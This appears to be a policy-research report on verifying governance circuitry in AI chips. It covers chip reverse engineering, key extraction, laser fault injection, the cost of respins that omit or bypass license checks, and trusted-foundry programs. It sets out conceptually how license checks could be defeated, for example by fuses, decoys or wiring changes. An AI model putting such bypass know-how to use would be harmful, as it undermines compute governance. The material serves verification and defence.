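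Photonic components are large enough to see easily, so a missing or additional modulator would be obvious. Their effect on light, however, depends on much smaller differences. Many photonic circuits work by controlling the phase of a light wave, meaning its position in its cycle. If a channel of length L slows light slightly more than the designer intended, the phase shifts by

Δφ = 2π × Δn × L / λ

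where λ is the wavelength and Δn is the change in the channel's effective refractive index, a measure of how much it slows the light. With a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, a channel one millimeter long and a change of just 0.001, the shift is about 65 percent of a full cycle. Widening the channel by roughly a nanometer can cause a change of this size, and none of the imaging methods in the table could detect it. Ordinary manufacturing errors have similar effects, so photonic chips need circuits that adjust the components after manufacture. Those circuits could correct a small deliberate change too, but someone who controlled them could also use them to spoil the results.

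A layout comparison also can't reveal what someone wrote into a chip's memory after manufacture. An analog chip that stores its weights in memory cells can have the correct layout but the wrong weights. Governance circuitry has the same problem, because the public key for the license check may be in fuses programmed after the chip left the foundry. The verifier would have to test whether the chip accepts licenses signed with the agreed key and rejects others.

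Governance functions are mostly digital, so inspectors can check them even on a chip whose main computing part is analog or photonic. The main exception is the noise source that generates secret keys, which is usually an analog circuit. It is small enough for a specialist to examine by hand, but the photographs could show only that its parts have the right shapes and connections. Checking that its output is unpredictable requires measurements on a working chip.

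## What reverse-engineering cases show about chips on older processes

An inspector can compare a chip with its layout file only if someone releases the file. If the chipmaker refuses, the inspector has to reverse-engineer the design from the silicon. The owner of an AI chip can use the same techniques to look for a way around the license check.

### From silicon to a readable design

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. They divide reverse engineering into recovering the netlist and understanding it.

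To recover a netlist, technicians first remove the chip's package with acid or a milling machine. They often cut through one chip to see what its layers are made of, then strip others one layer at a time, photographing each layer. Software stitches the images together, lines up the layers, and labels every wire, via and transistor. It then identifies the logic gates and traces the wires between them.

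The gates in the resulting netlist are unlabeled. Analysts divide them into groups, using clues such as position and the number of connections between gates, and compare each group with known circuits. In the running example, they might recognize the meter as a counter. They then work out the order of operations from the control logic, and finally what the whole circuit is for. In the papers Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, which run to December 2025, experts still did this last step by hand.

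Smaller features mainly make it harder to recover the netlist. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, by Torrance and James, describes the methods of Chipworks, a Canadian company that analyzed chips commercially. Optical microscopes are good enough for processes down to 250 nanometers, but chips at 180 nanometers and below require an electron microscope. Newer chips also have more layers and a wider range of materials, and by 2009 a laboratory needed more than a hundred recipes for removing layers.

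The difficulty of understanding a netlist depends much more on the number of gates than on the process node. A 9,000-gate signature checker is about as hard to understand at 28 nanometers as at 180. Larger circuits also take longer to image-stitch and trace, and mistakes accumulate. Karadağ and colleagues warn that most analysis software assumes an error-free netlist, but netlists recovered from real chips are rarely error-free.

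Public research concentrates on mature nodes. Most of the papers that name a process used chips at 180 to 28 nanometers, and only four covered 22 nanometers or below. Commercial laboratories may be well ahead, since Chipworks was extracting circuits from 45-nanometer chips in 2009. The published results are also hard to verify. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mainly because most released no software or data.

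### The MIFARE Classic card

The best-known public case is the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for public transport and building access made by the Dutch company NXP. More than a billion had shipped, and the card's encryption method had stayed secret for 14 years, when Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered the method from the chip in 2008 (*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*).

"Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag" (2008) describes how researchers dissolved a Mifare Classic card in acetone, polished away the chip's six layers with very fine sandpaper, and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope at 500x magnification. The paper does not name the chip's process, but it was probably 250 nanometers or larger, since an optical microscope was enough. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000.

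The chip has several thousand gates but only about 70 types. Once the researchers had marked an example of each type, their software found the other copies in under ten minutes. They knew that the cipher needed a 48-bit register and many XOR gates, and found both in one corner, next to what looked like a random-number generator, so they did not trace the whole chip. The cipher was equivalent to only about 400 simple gates. They traced its wires by hand, and later wrote software that found more than 95 percent of the metal connections. They recorded messages between a card and a reader to fill in what they had not traced.

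The design turned out to be weak. A cluster of 64 reprogrammable chips could try every 48-bit key in under 50 minutes. Nohl (2008) estimated that such a cluster would cost $100,000 but also listed an attack that took 30 seconds on a PC. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands then showed they could compute a card's secret keys from one recorded exchange with a reader. According to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, NXP asked a court to block publication and lost.

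Learning the design exposed the keys only because the cipher was weak. With a sound cipher and a 128-bit key, the same cluster would need about 10^20 years to try every key, even if the attacker knew every gate. Governance circuitry that uses standard, well-tested cryptography would not fail this way.

### Security chips and smaller features

The MIFARE chip had no protection against reverse engineering. In *On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process* (2015), Thomas and Nedospasov studied a much harder target, a secure microcontroller with no known breaks in over ten years of use. The chip had protective metal layers, encrypted memories and custom encryption circuits. They do not disclose its model or manufacturing process.

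The team photographed the chip's layers with an electron microscope and analyzed the images with their own software. The software followed the wire from an output of the flash memory until it reached a gate. An analyst identified each new type of gate once, and the software then recognized every other copy. A library for such a chip typically has only 60 to 100 types of cell. Within about a week, the team had found the memory connections and the registers that receive decrypted instructions, and had developed strategies for reading all the memories. They estimate that the same work would previously have taken several months. They use the software professionally, so they have an interest in showing that it works well.

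Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, tested how much an attacker could learn cheaply from a commercial 45-nanometer processor of about 97 square millimeters. Hydrofluoric acid stripped off all the wiring and exposed the transistors. This preparation took less than 40 minutes and cost a few dollars per chip, not counting the electron microscope, which then photographed the whole chip overnight in 8.5 hours.

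That is about five minutes per square millimeter, compared with at least 12 hours for Puschner and colleagues. Courbon's images were much coarser, with each pixel covering about 65 nanometers. They showed the positions and shapes of the logic cells but no wiring, so he could not extract a netlist from them. He could still make informed guesses about what some areas did. For example, 32 identical storage cells close together may be a 32-bit register. He tested the recognition software on only 0.4 percent of the chip.

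Researchers have also found a circuit similar to the signing circuit in the running example. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) describes recovering a circuit from a physical chip and locating its elliptic-curve cryptography, a common basis for digital signatures. In a related project, Lippmann, Bette and colleagues at the German chipmaker Infineon and several partners set out to develop a complete reverse-engineering process for chips at 40 nanometers and below.

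These cases suggest that a well-equipped laboratory can locate the governance circuitry on a mature-node chip within days or weeks. Recovering every gate and wire of a large chip is a much bigger job, and none of these teams reported doing it.

### Machine learning on netlists

Much recent work tries to automate the analysis with graph neural networks, which treat each gate as a point and each wire as a link. The network combines information about a gate and its neighbors, then predicts which part of the circuit the gate belongs to.

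GNN-RE, a 2021 graph neural network, assigned an average of 98.8 percent of gates to the right module in its developers' tests. Karadağ and colleagues caution that the test netlists were unusually easy because the design software had not merged logic across module boundaries. A 2024 machine-learning method for reprogrammable chips recovered circuits' functions with more than 90 percent accuracy, but only on custom circuits of two to four bits.

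More recent papers extend the approach in several directions:

- *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) trains a network based on GNN-RE on circuits written by language models. Many of these circuits contain mistakes, but their structure is realistic enough to learn from, which helps because real designs are scarce.
- *RELIC-GNN* (2025) looks for state registers, the storage cells that keep track of which step a circuit has reached, in netlists of millions of gates. In a license check, these cells would show an attacker where the chip decides whether to accept a license.
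- *ReVEAL* (2025) infers the internal structure of multipliers, so that other software can prove that they multiply correctly. Many signature checks depend on multiplying large numbers.

A network that labels gates accurately may help attackers more than inspectors. At 98.8 percent accuracy, it would mislabel about 108 gates in a 9,000-gate signature checker. An attacker could still find the checker easily, but an inspector looking for the 63-gate trigger described earlier could not tell it from the network's mistakes. An inspector who has the agreed netlist can avoid this problem by comparing it with the netlist recovered from the chip, without predicting what each gate does.

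### Learning the design, extracting keys and copying the chip

An opponent might use reverse engineering for three purposes. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system for such attacks that separates two of these purposes, stealing a design and stealing the information stored on a device.

| Goal | What the opponent needs | What the opponent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the design | Images of the relevant circuits | Knowledge of flaws and of where to attack |
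| Extract a secret key | Usually a working chip and a way to read its memory | The ability to sign in that chip's place |
| Copy the chip without its governance circuitry | A nearly perfect netlist of everything else, a new layout and a foundry | Chips that need no license |

Reverse engineering a chip's design helps outsiders most, because the foundry and the chipmaker already have the layout. The design alone does not let an owner forge a license, because the chip contains only the public key. The owner still needs to find a flaw or physically interfere with the chip.

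**Extracting a key** is easy if the designer built it into the chip's wiring or read-only memory. Radical Notion's *CWE-1278*, a copy of an entry in a public catalog of hardware weaknesses, warns that such a key is the same in every device and that an attacker can read it from images of the chip. An attacker who delayered and imaged one chip could impersonate every device that shares the key.

Designers can instead store a different key in each chip's flash memory, where photographs of the layout do not reveal it. An attacker may still be able to read it while the chip is running. Thomas and Nedospasov describe a method in which the attacker stops the processor from jumping between parts of a program, so it steps through the memory one address at a time. The attacker records the contents by placing a fine needle on the right wires. Encrypting the memory does not stop this, because the processor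 has to decrypt each instruction before running it. SRLabs said in a 2011 talk, *Reviving Smart Card Analysis*, that most modern smart cards were vulnerable to having their software read out. Fuses are not always safe either, since researchers have read secrets from those in the RP2350, a commercial microcontroller.

Starbug and Nohl (2008), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, estimate that breaking the security modules in cash machines usually costs more than $100,000. Much of the cost of an attack goes into studying the first chip, so later chips of the same type are cheaper to attack. Starbug and Nohl recommend a different key for every user. An attacker would then still have to open and probe each chip.

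**Copying the chip** requires far more complete information, but it is possible for simpler chips. Torrance and James mention companies that reverse-engineer discontinued parts to make replacements for aircraft, ships and nuclear reactors. The copier first extracts a netlist of transistors, then converts it into logic gates, memories and analog blocks, according to *Reverse Engineering* on the blog of Tekmos, a chip company.

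Even a small error rate is a serious problem for someone copying a whole chip. The 28-nanometer chip that Puschner and colleagues inspected has about 1.5 million cells. If each cell drives one wire and software traces 99.99 percent of the wires correctly, about 150 will be wrong, and a single wrong wire could make the copy fail. Someone who only wanted to find the license check could ignore most of these errors.

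A copier could disable the license check without understanding it, by fixing the throttle's input permanently at "licensed". But the copy would have no registered key, so a verifier who requested a signature from it would notice. Analog and photonic AI chips would be especially hard to copy, because another foundry's process would slightly change how their components behave.

### Whether a public design helps the attacker

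The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Nohl and colleagues apply the same principle to chips, arguing that tamper protection can guard a key but does little to hide a circuit, because the circuit's structure remains in the silicon. Secrecy also kept independent experts from finding the MIFARE cipher's flaws before a billion cards were in use.

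If governance circuitry follows this principle, its designers can publish it, and easy reverse engineering then mainly helps inspectors. Baker and colleagues call for well-vetted, open-source designs for AI chips' security features. An inspector with a public design only has to compare the chip with it. Without one, the inspector has to understand the whole circuit and decide whether each part is legitimate, while an attacker needs to find just one weak point.

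The main objection is that Kerckhoffs' principle concerns ciphers, which have no physical location, while an attacker who knows a circuit's layout knows where to aim. Courbon notes that a laser with a spot about one micrometer wide can disturb a single logic cell on a 45-nanometer chip. Researchers at the smart-card company Gemalto used partial reverse engineering to aim a laser only at the cells of interest (Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues, 2014, *Increasing the efficiency of laser fault injections*). *Combining Image Processing and Laser Fault Injections for Characterizing a Hardware AES* (Courbon, Fournier and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar approach applied to an encryption circuit. Hepp and colleagues also list a design's public availability among the factors that affect how easy an attack is.

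By a rough calculation, a map of the chip could cut an attacker's search from years to hours or less. A chip of 100 square millimeters has about 100 million places to aim a one-micrometer spot, and trying them all at one per second would take about three years. At 65 nanometers, the signature checker covers only 0.014 square millimeters, or 14,000 places, which would take about four hours to try. An attacker who knew which cell stores the result could try it within seconds. The attacker would also have to find the right moment to fire, and Courbon suggests measuring the chip's power draw to find it.

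One successful fault could be enough to defeat the license check. If it made the chip accept a forged license with a very large computing allowance, the owner might never need another license. Designers could limit the damage by capping the allowance that any one license can grant.

The objection is therefore correct about physical attacks, but it does not show that keeping the layout secret would help for long. Courbon mapped the cells of a 45-nanometer chip overnight, and an attacker has to do this only once for each chip design. Secrecy could last longer if nobody tried to map the chip, as it did with MIFARE, but a government that wanted to evade licensing would have a strong reason to try. At mature nodes, designers should assume that the attacker has a map of the chip and add protections that work anyway, such as light sensors and repeated checks in different parts of the chip. Repeated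 checks have limits, because attackers can buy lasers that hit several spots at once.

A chipmaker can also publish the logic without publishing the layout. It could give inspectors a reduced layout file in confidence, so they would not have to work from the silicon alone. Keeping that file confidential would deny casual attackers the easiest guide to the chip.

Unusual cell designs can hinder inspectors, much as camouflaged gates do. Courbon examined a 90-nanometer smart-card chip whose transistors form a regular pattern, because the metal wiring alone determines what each cell does. His quick method could not tell the cells apart, and an inspector who photographed only the transistors would have the same difficulty.

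## What mask and redesign costs say about leaving the circuitry out

An outsider who wants a copy of a chip without its license check has to recover nearly the whole netlist first. The chipmaker already has the netlist and could order an ungoverned version from its usual foundry. A changed layout needs new masks, so mask prices give a first estimate of the cost.

### Mask prices since 2017

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) collected prices at eight process nodes to work out when a data-center operator should build its own chips on older processes. A mask set cost $65,000 at 250 nanometers, $290,000 at 130, $700,000 at 65, $2.25 million at 28 and $5.7 million at 16. Newer processes print finer details in more layers, so they need more masks, and each mask costs more to make.

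Prices at mature nodes seem to have changed little since then. OMEGA's *TSMC 130 nm status* (2026), from a French public laboratory that designs chips for physics experiments, lists an engineering run at $300,000 for 130 nanometers and $750,000 for 65 nanometers. Such a run normally includes a full mask set and a few wafers. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a 28-nanometer chip that runs small language models, puts a mask set at $2 million to $3 million.

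Research laboratories report lower prices, perhaps because they get better terms. The Paul Scherrer Institute's undated slides, *TSMC 28nm overview*, quote Kostas Kloukinas of CERN as putting a full 28-nanometer mask set at $1.2 million. The slides also list $500,000 at 65 nanometers. Recent prices at 16 nanometers are uncertain. *Looking beyond 28nm CMOS* (Kloukinas, 2026) puts a mask set at about $12 million on one slide and the one-time costs at $2 million to $5 million on another.

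### The cost per chip

If a mask set costs M and the chipmaker uses it for N ungoverned chips, the masks add M / N to the cost of each chip. The table uses the 2017 prices.

| Process node | Mask set in 2017 | More recent prices | Per chip, 100,000 chips | Per chip, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | | $0.65 | $6.50 |
| 130 nm | $290,000 | $300,000, with some wafers | $2.90 | $29 |
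| 65 nm | $700,000 | $500,000 to $750,000 | $7 | $70 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $1.2 million to $3 million | $22.50 | $225 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | Up to about $12 million | $57 | $570 |

The cost per chip of a second mask set depends as much on the number of chips made as on the process. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that its smaller design, a 520-square-millimeter chip made at 28 nanometers, would cost $64 to $77 to manufacture, package and test. A second mask set would add about a third to that cost if spread over 100,000 chips, but about three times that cost if spread over 10,000.

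Design labor depends on how much of the chip the engineers have to redo. Khazraee and colleagues estimate that turning a netlist into a finished layout costs about 13 cents per gate at 28 nanometers. At that rate, the 9,000-gate signature checker accounts for only about $1,200 of labor. Removing it would take more work, because engineers have to check that the rest of the chip still functions. Redoing the whole layout of a deep-learning accelerator with 1.5 million gates would cost about $200,000 in labor and, in the same estimate, about $300,000 in software licenses. The University of Cambridge's *ASIC Costs*, an undated teaching page, gives a more expensive example, in which ten hardware engineers work on a chip for six months at a cost of $1.25 million.

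By the Cambridge figure, a 28-nanometer version of the chip without the governance circuitry would cost $3.5 million, or $35 per chip over 100,000 chips and $350 per chip over 10,000. This estimate is probably too high for a chipmaker that only wants to remove a circuit, since it can reuse nearly all of its design code.

Testing takes time as well as money. In Siemens EDA's latest industry survey, described below, checking that a design works took roughly half of project time. If the throttle controls the chip's clock, a chipmaker that removes it must retest everything that depends on the clock. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* estimates that each revision then takes a few months to manufacture and package. The chipmaker can sell the governed version in the meantime, so the delay postpones only sales of the ungoverned version.

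Sometimes a chipmaker cannot get a respin at any price. According to OMEGA, TSMC decided to stop accepting new designs and mask revisions for its 130- and 90-nanometer processes from October 1, 2026, though it will keep making existing products. After that date, chipmakers could not have TSMC add governance circuitry to existing chips on these processes or remove it from them. OMEGA expected a delay of about 12 months if it moved its own chip to TSMC's 65-nanometer process, and about 18 months if it moved to a 110-nanometer process at UMC.

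### Which omissions need new masks

Masks determine only the shapes on a chip. A chipmaker pays for extra masks if it changes those shapes after buying the first set, but not if it makes the change earlier or alters only what the finished chip stores. It could leave out or defeat the license check in five ways:

| Method | New masks | Extra mask cost at 28 nm | Could the chip still sign challenges? |
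|---|---|---|---|
| Never designing it in | None | None | No, unless it has a separate signing circuit |
| Full respin | All layers | $2.25 million | Yes, if the signing circuit stays |
| Wiring-only respin | A few layers | Roughly $150,000 | Yes, if the signing circuit stays connected |
| Fuse or firmware | None | None | Yes |
| Decoy in the original design | None | None | Yes, if only the license check is fake |

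**Never designing the governance circuitry in** is the cheapest method. The chipmaker has to buy one mask set for any chip anyway, and it saves the work of designing the circuitry. It would need a second set only if it also sold a governed version, for example to buyers who insist on attestation.

A full respin replaces every mask, so the chipmaker can delete the circuit and use the space for something else. The per-chip calculation describes this case.

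**A wiring-only respin** keeps the transistors and changes some of the metal layers above them. Chipmakers often fix bugs this way, and a small wiring change could disconnect the throttle. If a 28-nanometer mask set has about 45 equally priced masks, replacing three would cost $150,000, or $1.50 per chip over 100,000 chips.

Two AI chip designs rely on changes of this kind. Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds the weights of a language model into its 6-nanometer chips. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that the company changes two metal layers to make a chip for a new model, and that customers can have working cards within two months of supplying the weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system of 16 different chips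 at 5 nanometers that share 60 of their 70 masks. Updating the model would require $36.9 million of new masks, 92.3 percent less than 16 full sets. The savings would be smaller at mature nodes, because the shared layers at 5 nanometers include the most expensive masks.

An inspector who photographed the chip only from the back would probably miss a disconnected license check, because those images show little of the wiring.

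**A fuse or firmware setting** lets the chipmaker produce governed and ungoverned chips from the same masks. The company that tests the chips may already program their fuses, so setting one more would cost almost nothing. Chipmakers commonly sell one design as several products by switching off parts of it. To prevent this, the design must have no fuse that bypasses the throttle and no firmware command that overrides it. An inspector could check for such a fuse in the agreed netlist, but would also have to check that the chip matches the netlist.

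A decoy, such as a real signature checker whose output isn't connected to anything, needs no extra masks if the chipmaker includes it from the start. To give inspectors genuine chips and everyone else decoys, the chipmaker would need different masks for the two versions or a hidden fuse.

The price of a second mask set therefore matters mainly to a chipmaker that has already built working governance circuitry, cannot disable it with a fuse or firmware, and wants to sell both versions. Even then, changing the wiring would usually be cheaper than a full respin.

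If a photonic processor has a separate control chip, its maker would need new masks only for the control chip and could use the same photonic chip in both versions.

### Shared wafer runs

A customer who needs only a few chips can avoid buying a mask set by joining a shared wafer run, where one mask set carries many customers' designs and each customer pays for part of the area.

CNX Software's *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die* (2025) describes a run on a 180-nanometer process, priced at $7,000 for 1,000 unpackaged chips. At this rate, 15,000 chips would cost $105,000, the same as Khazraee and colleagues' figure for a full 180-nanometer mask set. The largest slot in a later run has 12.92 square millimeters for the customer's circuits, according to Crowd Supply's *gf180mcu run 3*. That area fits about a million simple gates, and the signature checker would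 take less than 1 percent of it. Customers may keep their designs closed, so outsiders may not know whether a chip contains governance circuitry.

Other services supply fewer chips. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) advertises shared runs at the German research institute IHP that take six to eight months and deliver 20 unpackaged chips in the basic offer. The Paul Scherrer Institute's slides list 100 chips from a shared 28-nanometer run, with a guessed price of about $40,000 for the smallest size. Places on shared runs can also be scarce. *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*, from Europractice, a European service that arranges access to foundries, lists shared runs on TSMC processes from 90 to 7 nanometers in 2025 and warns that several are "extremely loaded".

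Mask prices therefore do little to stop a university or startup from making a small ungoverned AI chip. Such chips add little to the world's AI computing power, since a million gates at 180 nanometers cannot do much and few services deliver more than a thousand chips at a time. But a large chipmaker could also use a shared run to test a new version of the control circuits before buying a full mask set. Verifiers could use the same services to make cheap reference copies of governance circuitry and try to break them.

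### How often the first chips work

A respin might fail, and the chipmaker would then have to pay for another. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on chips with a fixed design said their first silicon, the first chips made from a new design, was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, put the historical rate at about 30 percent.

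Changes in who answered may partly explain the decline. The survey's summary, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), counts 320 participants who worked on such chips, so 5 percent is only about 16 people. Many participants design processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex. Siemens EDA also changed its recruitment method in 2024 and considers that year the best basis for comparison, so the older 30 percent is less useful. Foster cautions that the survey does not establish what caused the decline. Siemens EDA sells software for checking designs, so it benefits when chipmakers worry about these failures. A small neuromorphic chip on a mature node is simpler than most of the chips in the survey and probably has better odds.

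These numbers overstate the risk for an ungoverned version. Most of the design would already have worked in the governed chip, and the engineers would be removing a function or disconnecting it. Logic errors cause more respins than any other type of flaw, according to eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design*, and a design that already works in silicon should contain fewer of them. If the first attempt failed, a second full mask set at 28 nanometers would add another $22.50 per chip over 100,000 chips.

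Frequent respins also give a dishonest chipmaker opportunities to remove or disconnect the license check. If a bug in the governed chip already requires new masks, making this change in the same revision adds no mask cost. SemiAnalysis counts six revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server processor before it shipped, and 12 of its successor, Sapphire Rapids, by mid-2022. An inspector who approved the layout of one revision would have to examine the changes in every later one, including those the chipmaker described as routine repairs.

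### Whether the cost deters anyone

A chipmaker would find an ungoverned version profitable if

N × p > F

where N is the number of ungoverned chips it sells, p is the extra profit on each one, and F is the one-time cost of making the change. Suppose some buyers will pay an extra $100 to avoid licensing. The chipmaker would have to sell 35,000 chips to recover $3.5 million for new masks and design labor, but only 1,500 to recover the cost of three new masks.

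Either cost is small for expensive chips. Masks that add $22.50 to the cost of each chip would account for about 0.2 percent of the price of a $10,000 AI accelerator. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* suggests a retail price of $200 to $500 for its chip, and the same masks would account for 5 to 11 percent of that. A government that wanted its own companies to have unlicensed chips would not need to make a profit, so a few million dollars would hardly discourage it.

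The cost of a second mask set could deter smaller companies from making a separate version without the governance circuitry. A 28-nanometer mask set at $2.25 million would have cost Lightelligence about 15 percent of its 2025 revenue. But a company of that size might also be the least willing to pay for the circuitry, and if it left the circuitry out of its only version, it would not need a second mask set.

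Designers can make the governance logic more expensive to leave out by entangling it with functions the chip needs. The throttle could be part of the circuit that generates the chip's clock signal, and the signature checker could share multipliers with the main processor. Deleting the license check would then damage the chip, so anyone who did it would have to redesign and retest the surrounding circuits. The cost would be closer to the Cambridge example's $1.25 million than to $1,200.

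Entangling does less to prevent a bypass. With only a small wiring change, the chipmaker can leave every gate in place and fix the throttle's input at "licensed". A better design would have no such input. In an analog chip, for example, the license could supply a key that decrypts the calibration settings, without which the results would be inaccurate. This would be a real obstacle for an owner, but the chipmaker measures those settings when it tests the chip, so it could store an unencrypted copy and change the circuit to use it.

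Entangling also makes an honest chipmaker's work harder. A bug in the license logic could stop the whole chip from working, and inspectors would have to understand more of the design to check a license function spread across it. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that security problems have become more visible among the causes of respins. Entangling is therefore most useful when the verifier trusts the chipmaker and worries about the foundry or the owner, who would have to work out what depends on the license check before removing it.

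### Who would notice

A chip without a valid key fails attestation but still gives the same answers as a governed chip, so someone who only used it for AI would see no difference. Its owner would probably know that it lacked a valid key and would have little reason to tell anyone.

An outsider would notice the missing circuitry only after asking for a signature, and the owner needs a reason to provide one. A cloud customer could refuse to run its programs on chips that fail attestation, and a government could make attestation a condition of an export license. Neither measure would affect an owner who buys ungoverned chips privately, uses them in its own data center and never declares them.

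A chip that signs challenges but has no working throttle is harder to detect because it passes attestation. A verifier could let the chip's license run out and then time a known calculation. If the chip does not slow down, the license check is not working. The owner could make the chip run slowly during the test, so the verifier would also need evidence of how fast it runs at other times.

Production records could reveal undeclared chips. The foundry and the mask shop would know about an order for a second mask set, and a verifier with access to their records could ask what it was for. The verifier could also compare the number of registered keys with the number of chips made, but this comparison is imprecise because some chips on every wafer are defective. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates 69 to 86 good chips per wafer, depending on the defect rate. Over 1,000 wafers, a chipmaker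 could hide up to 17,000 working chips by reporting the lower number, unless someone counted the rejected ones.

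## What government trusted-foundry programs achieved

Production records are reliable only if the people who keep them are trustworthy. The US military must likewise trust the people who make the chips for its weapons, and since 2004 it has dealt with this problem mainly by vetting the manufacturers. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), written by advisers to the secretary of defense, explains why vetting is needed. A foreign foundry could steal a classified design, add hidden functions or make a chip wear out early. The board did not expect tests or reverse engineering to catch such changes reliably, and concluded that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication".

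A government factory was not a good alternative. The National Security Agency (NSA) had one, but it had become obsolete, and the board judged it too expensive to keep up to date. The military also bought only about 1 to 2 percent of the world's chips, too few to influence where companies built their factories.

### How a supplier becomes trusted

The Trusted Foundry program began in 2004 as a contract with IBM. The government paid for a set amount of manufacturing each year and lost any it did not use. IBM had to give two years' notice before retiring a process, and staff who handled sensitive work could hold security clearances up to the Secret level. Budget records from the Department of Defense (2010) list the program's cost as about $35 million to $41 million a year from 2009 to 2011.

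The Pentagon later added other suppliers. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies for separate steps, including design, mask-making, manufacturing, packaging and testing. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation at a defense industry conference, lists what this involves: security-cleared buildings and staff, a documented chain of custody, control over design changes, and internal and external audits.

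In the running example, auditors would check who could open the layout file that contains the license check, and whether anyone could swap wafers on the way to packaging. They might not open a finished chip to see whether the license check was intact.

Accredited companies pay for their own security measures, according to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014). They may also make ordinary products without these measures, so a customer has to ask for the trusted process in the contract. A label naming an accredited foundry therefore doesn't show that a chip went through the trusted process.

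The program had 62 accredited facilities in July 2014, including 17 foundries. Chen and Shen reported in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* that it had 83 accredited companies by September 2024. A chart in the NDIA presentation lists process nodes from 3 micrometers to 5 nanometers and classifies only those at 10 nanometers and below as state-of-the-art. The listed nodes include 130, 90, 65, 45 and 40 nanometers, but not 28.

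Most of the military's chips fall outside the program. The purchasing rule applies to chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use. In 2014, custom-made chips were under 2 percent of those the Pentagon bought. Reprogrammable chips, which weapons designers often use instead, came from foreign factories. A draft rule in the 2005 report would also have exempted custom analog chips with no digital logic. It would have required a trusted foundry for an analog AI processor with digital control circuits, but perhaps not for a purely photonic die.

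### What happened when IBM sold its factories

Relying on one company for advanced chips became a problem in October 2014, when IBM announced it would transfer its chip manufacturing to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. Government auditors saw no near-term alternative to IBM's foundry services, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak's (2015) testimony to Congress. The Pentagon had 63 other trusted suppliers, 15 of them with factories, but none offered leading-edge processes that met its needs, and industry officials said defense companies had made little use of them. The auditors counted anything at 90 nanometers or below as leading-edge, so the shortage included processes that are now mature.

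The sale went through in July 2015. According to the Potomac Institute, a review of foreign investment led to a separate US subsidiary with its own security agreement. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2016) lists both former IBM factories under that subsidiary six months after the sale. About 30 percent of the Pentagon's major weapons programs still depended on this one foundry operation in 2017, according to Department of Defense budget records.

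The military has kept its access since then, although the factories have changed. GlobalFoundries gained accreditation for its factory in Malta, New York, including its 12-nanometer process (Electronics360, *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier*, 2023). It also won a third ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion (I-Connect007, *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*). A former IBM factory in East Fishkill, New York, now belongs to onsemi, which makes power chips there. The factory received accreditation under its new owner in October 2024 (I-Connect007, *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense*, 2024).

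The program secured a supply of custom chips from vetted factories for two decades, but it is unknown whether it prevented any Trojans. Nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry-inserted Trojan anywhere, so the lack of confirmed cases at accredited foundries does not show that vetting prevented them.

### Research on finding changes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the TRUST program to see whether inspectors could find changes to chips, which the Defense Science Board had doubted. Collins (2007), in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort*, assumed that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry, skilled people and plenty of time. A red team led by MIT Lincoln Laboratory took part, the University of Southern California supplied test chips, and contractors such as Raytheon developed ways to find changes. The methods they tried included X-ray imaging and cutting into chips with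 an ion beam while photographing them, according to Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*.

TRUST counted any change to a chip as something to find, so inspectors did not have to decide whether it was malicious. In the first phase, a team examining a chip from an untrusted foundry had to meet four targets:

- find 90 percent of the altered transistors
- wrongly flag no more than one transistor in 1,000
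- examine a chip of 100,000 transistors
- finish within 480 hours of combined human and machine time

Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, calculated how large a test had to be to show that a team had met the detection target. If the inspectors find every one of M altered transistors, their formula simplifies to

P = (1 − C)^(1 / (M + 1))

where C is the desired level of confidence and P is the lowest detection rate consistent with the result. For 90 percent confidence, finding 21 out of 21 gives a P of 0.90, so a chip with fewer than 21 altered transistors could not prove that a team had met the target.

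DARPA's *TRUST* page describes how the targets became stricter in each phase but does not give the detection rates the teams achieved. A later experiment by Puschner and colleagues suggests that the first-phase targets were realistic for mature nodes. Their method found all 30 changes at 40 nanometers and above, which gives a P of 0.93, and took less than 60 hours per chip, not counting preparation. However, it did less well at 28 nanometers and left most of the wiring unchecked.

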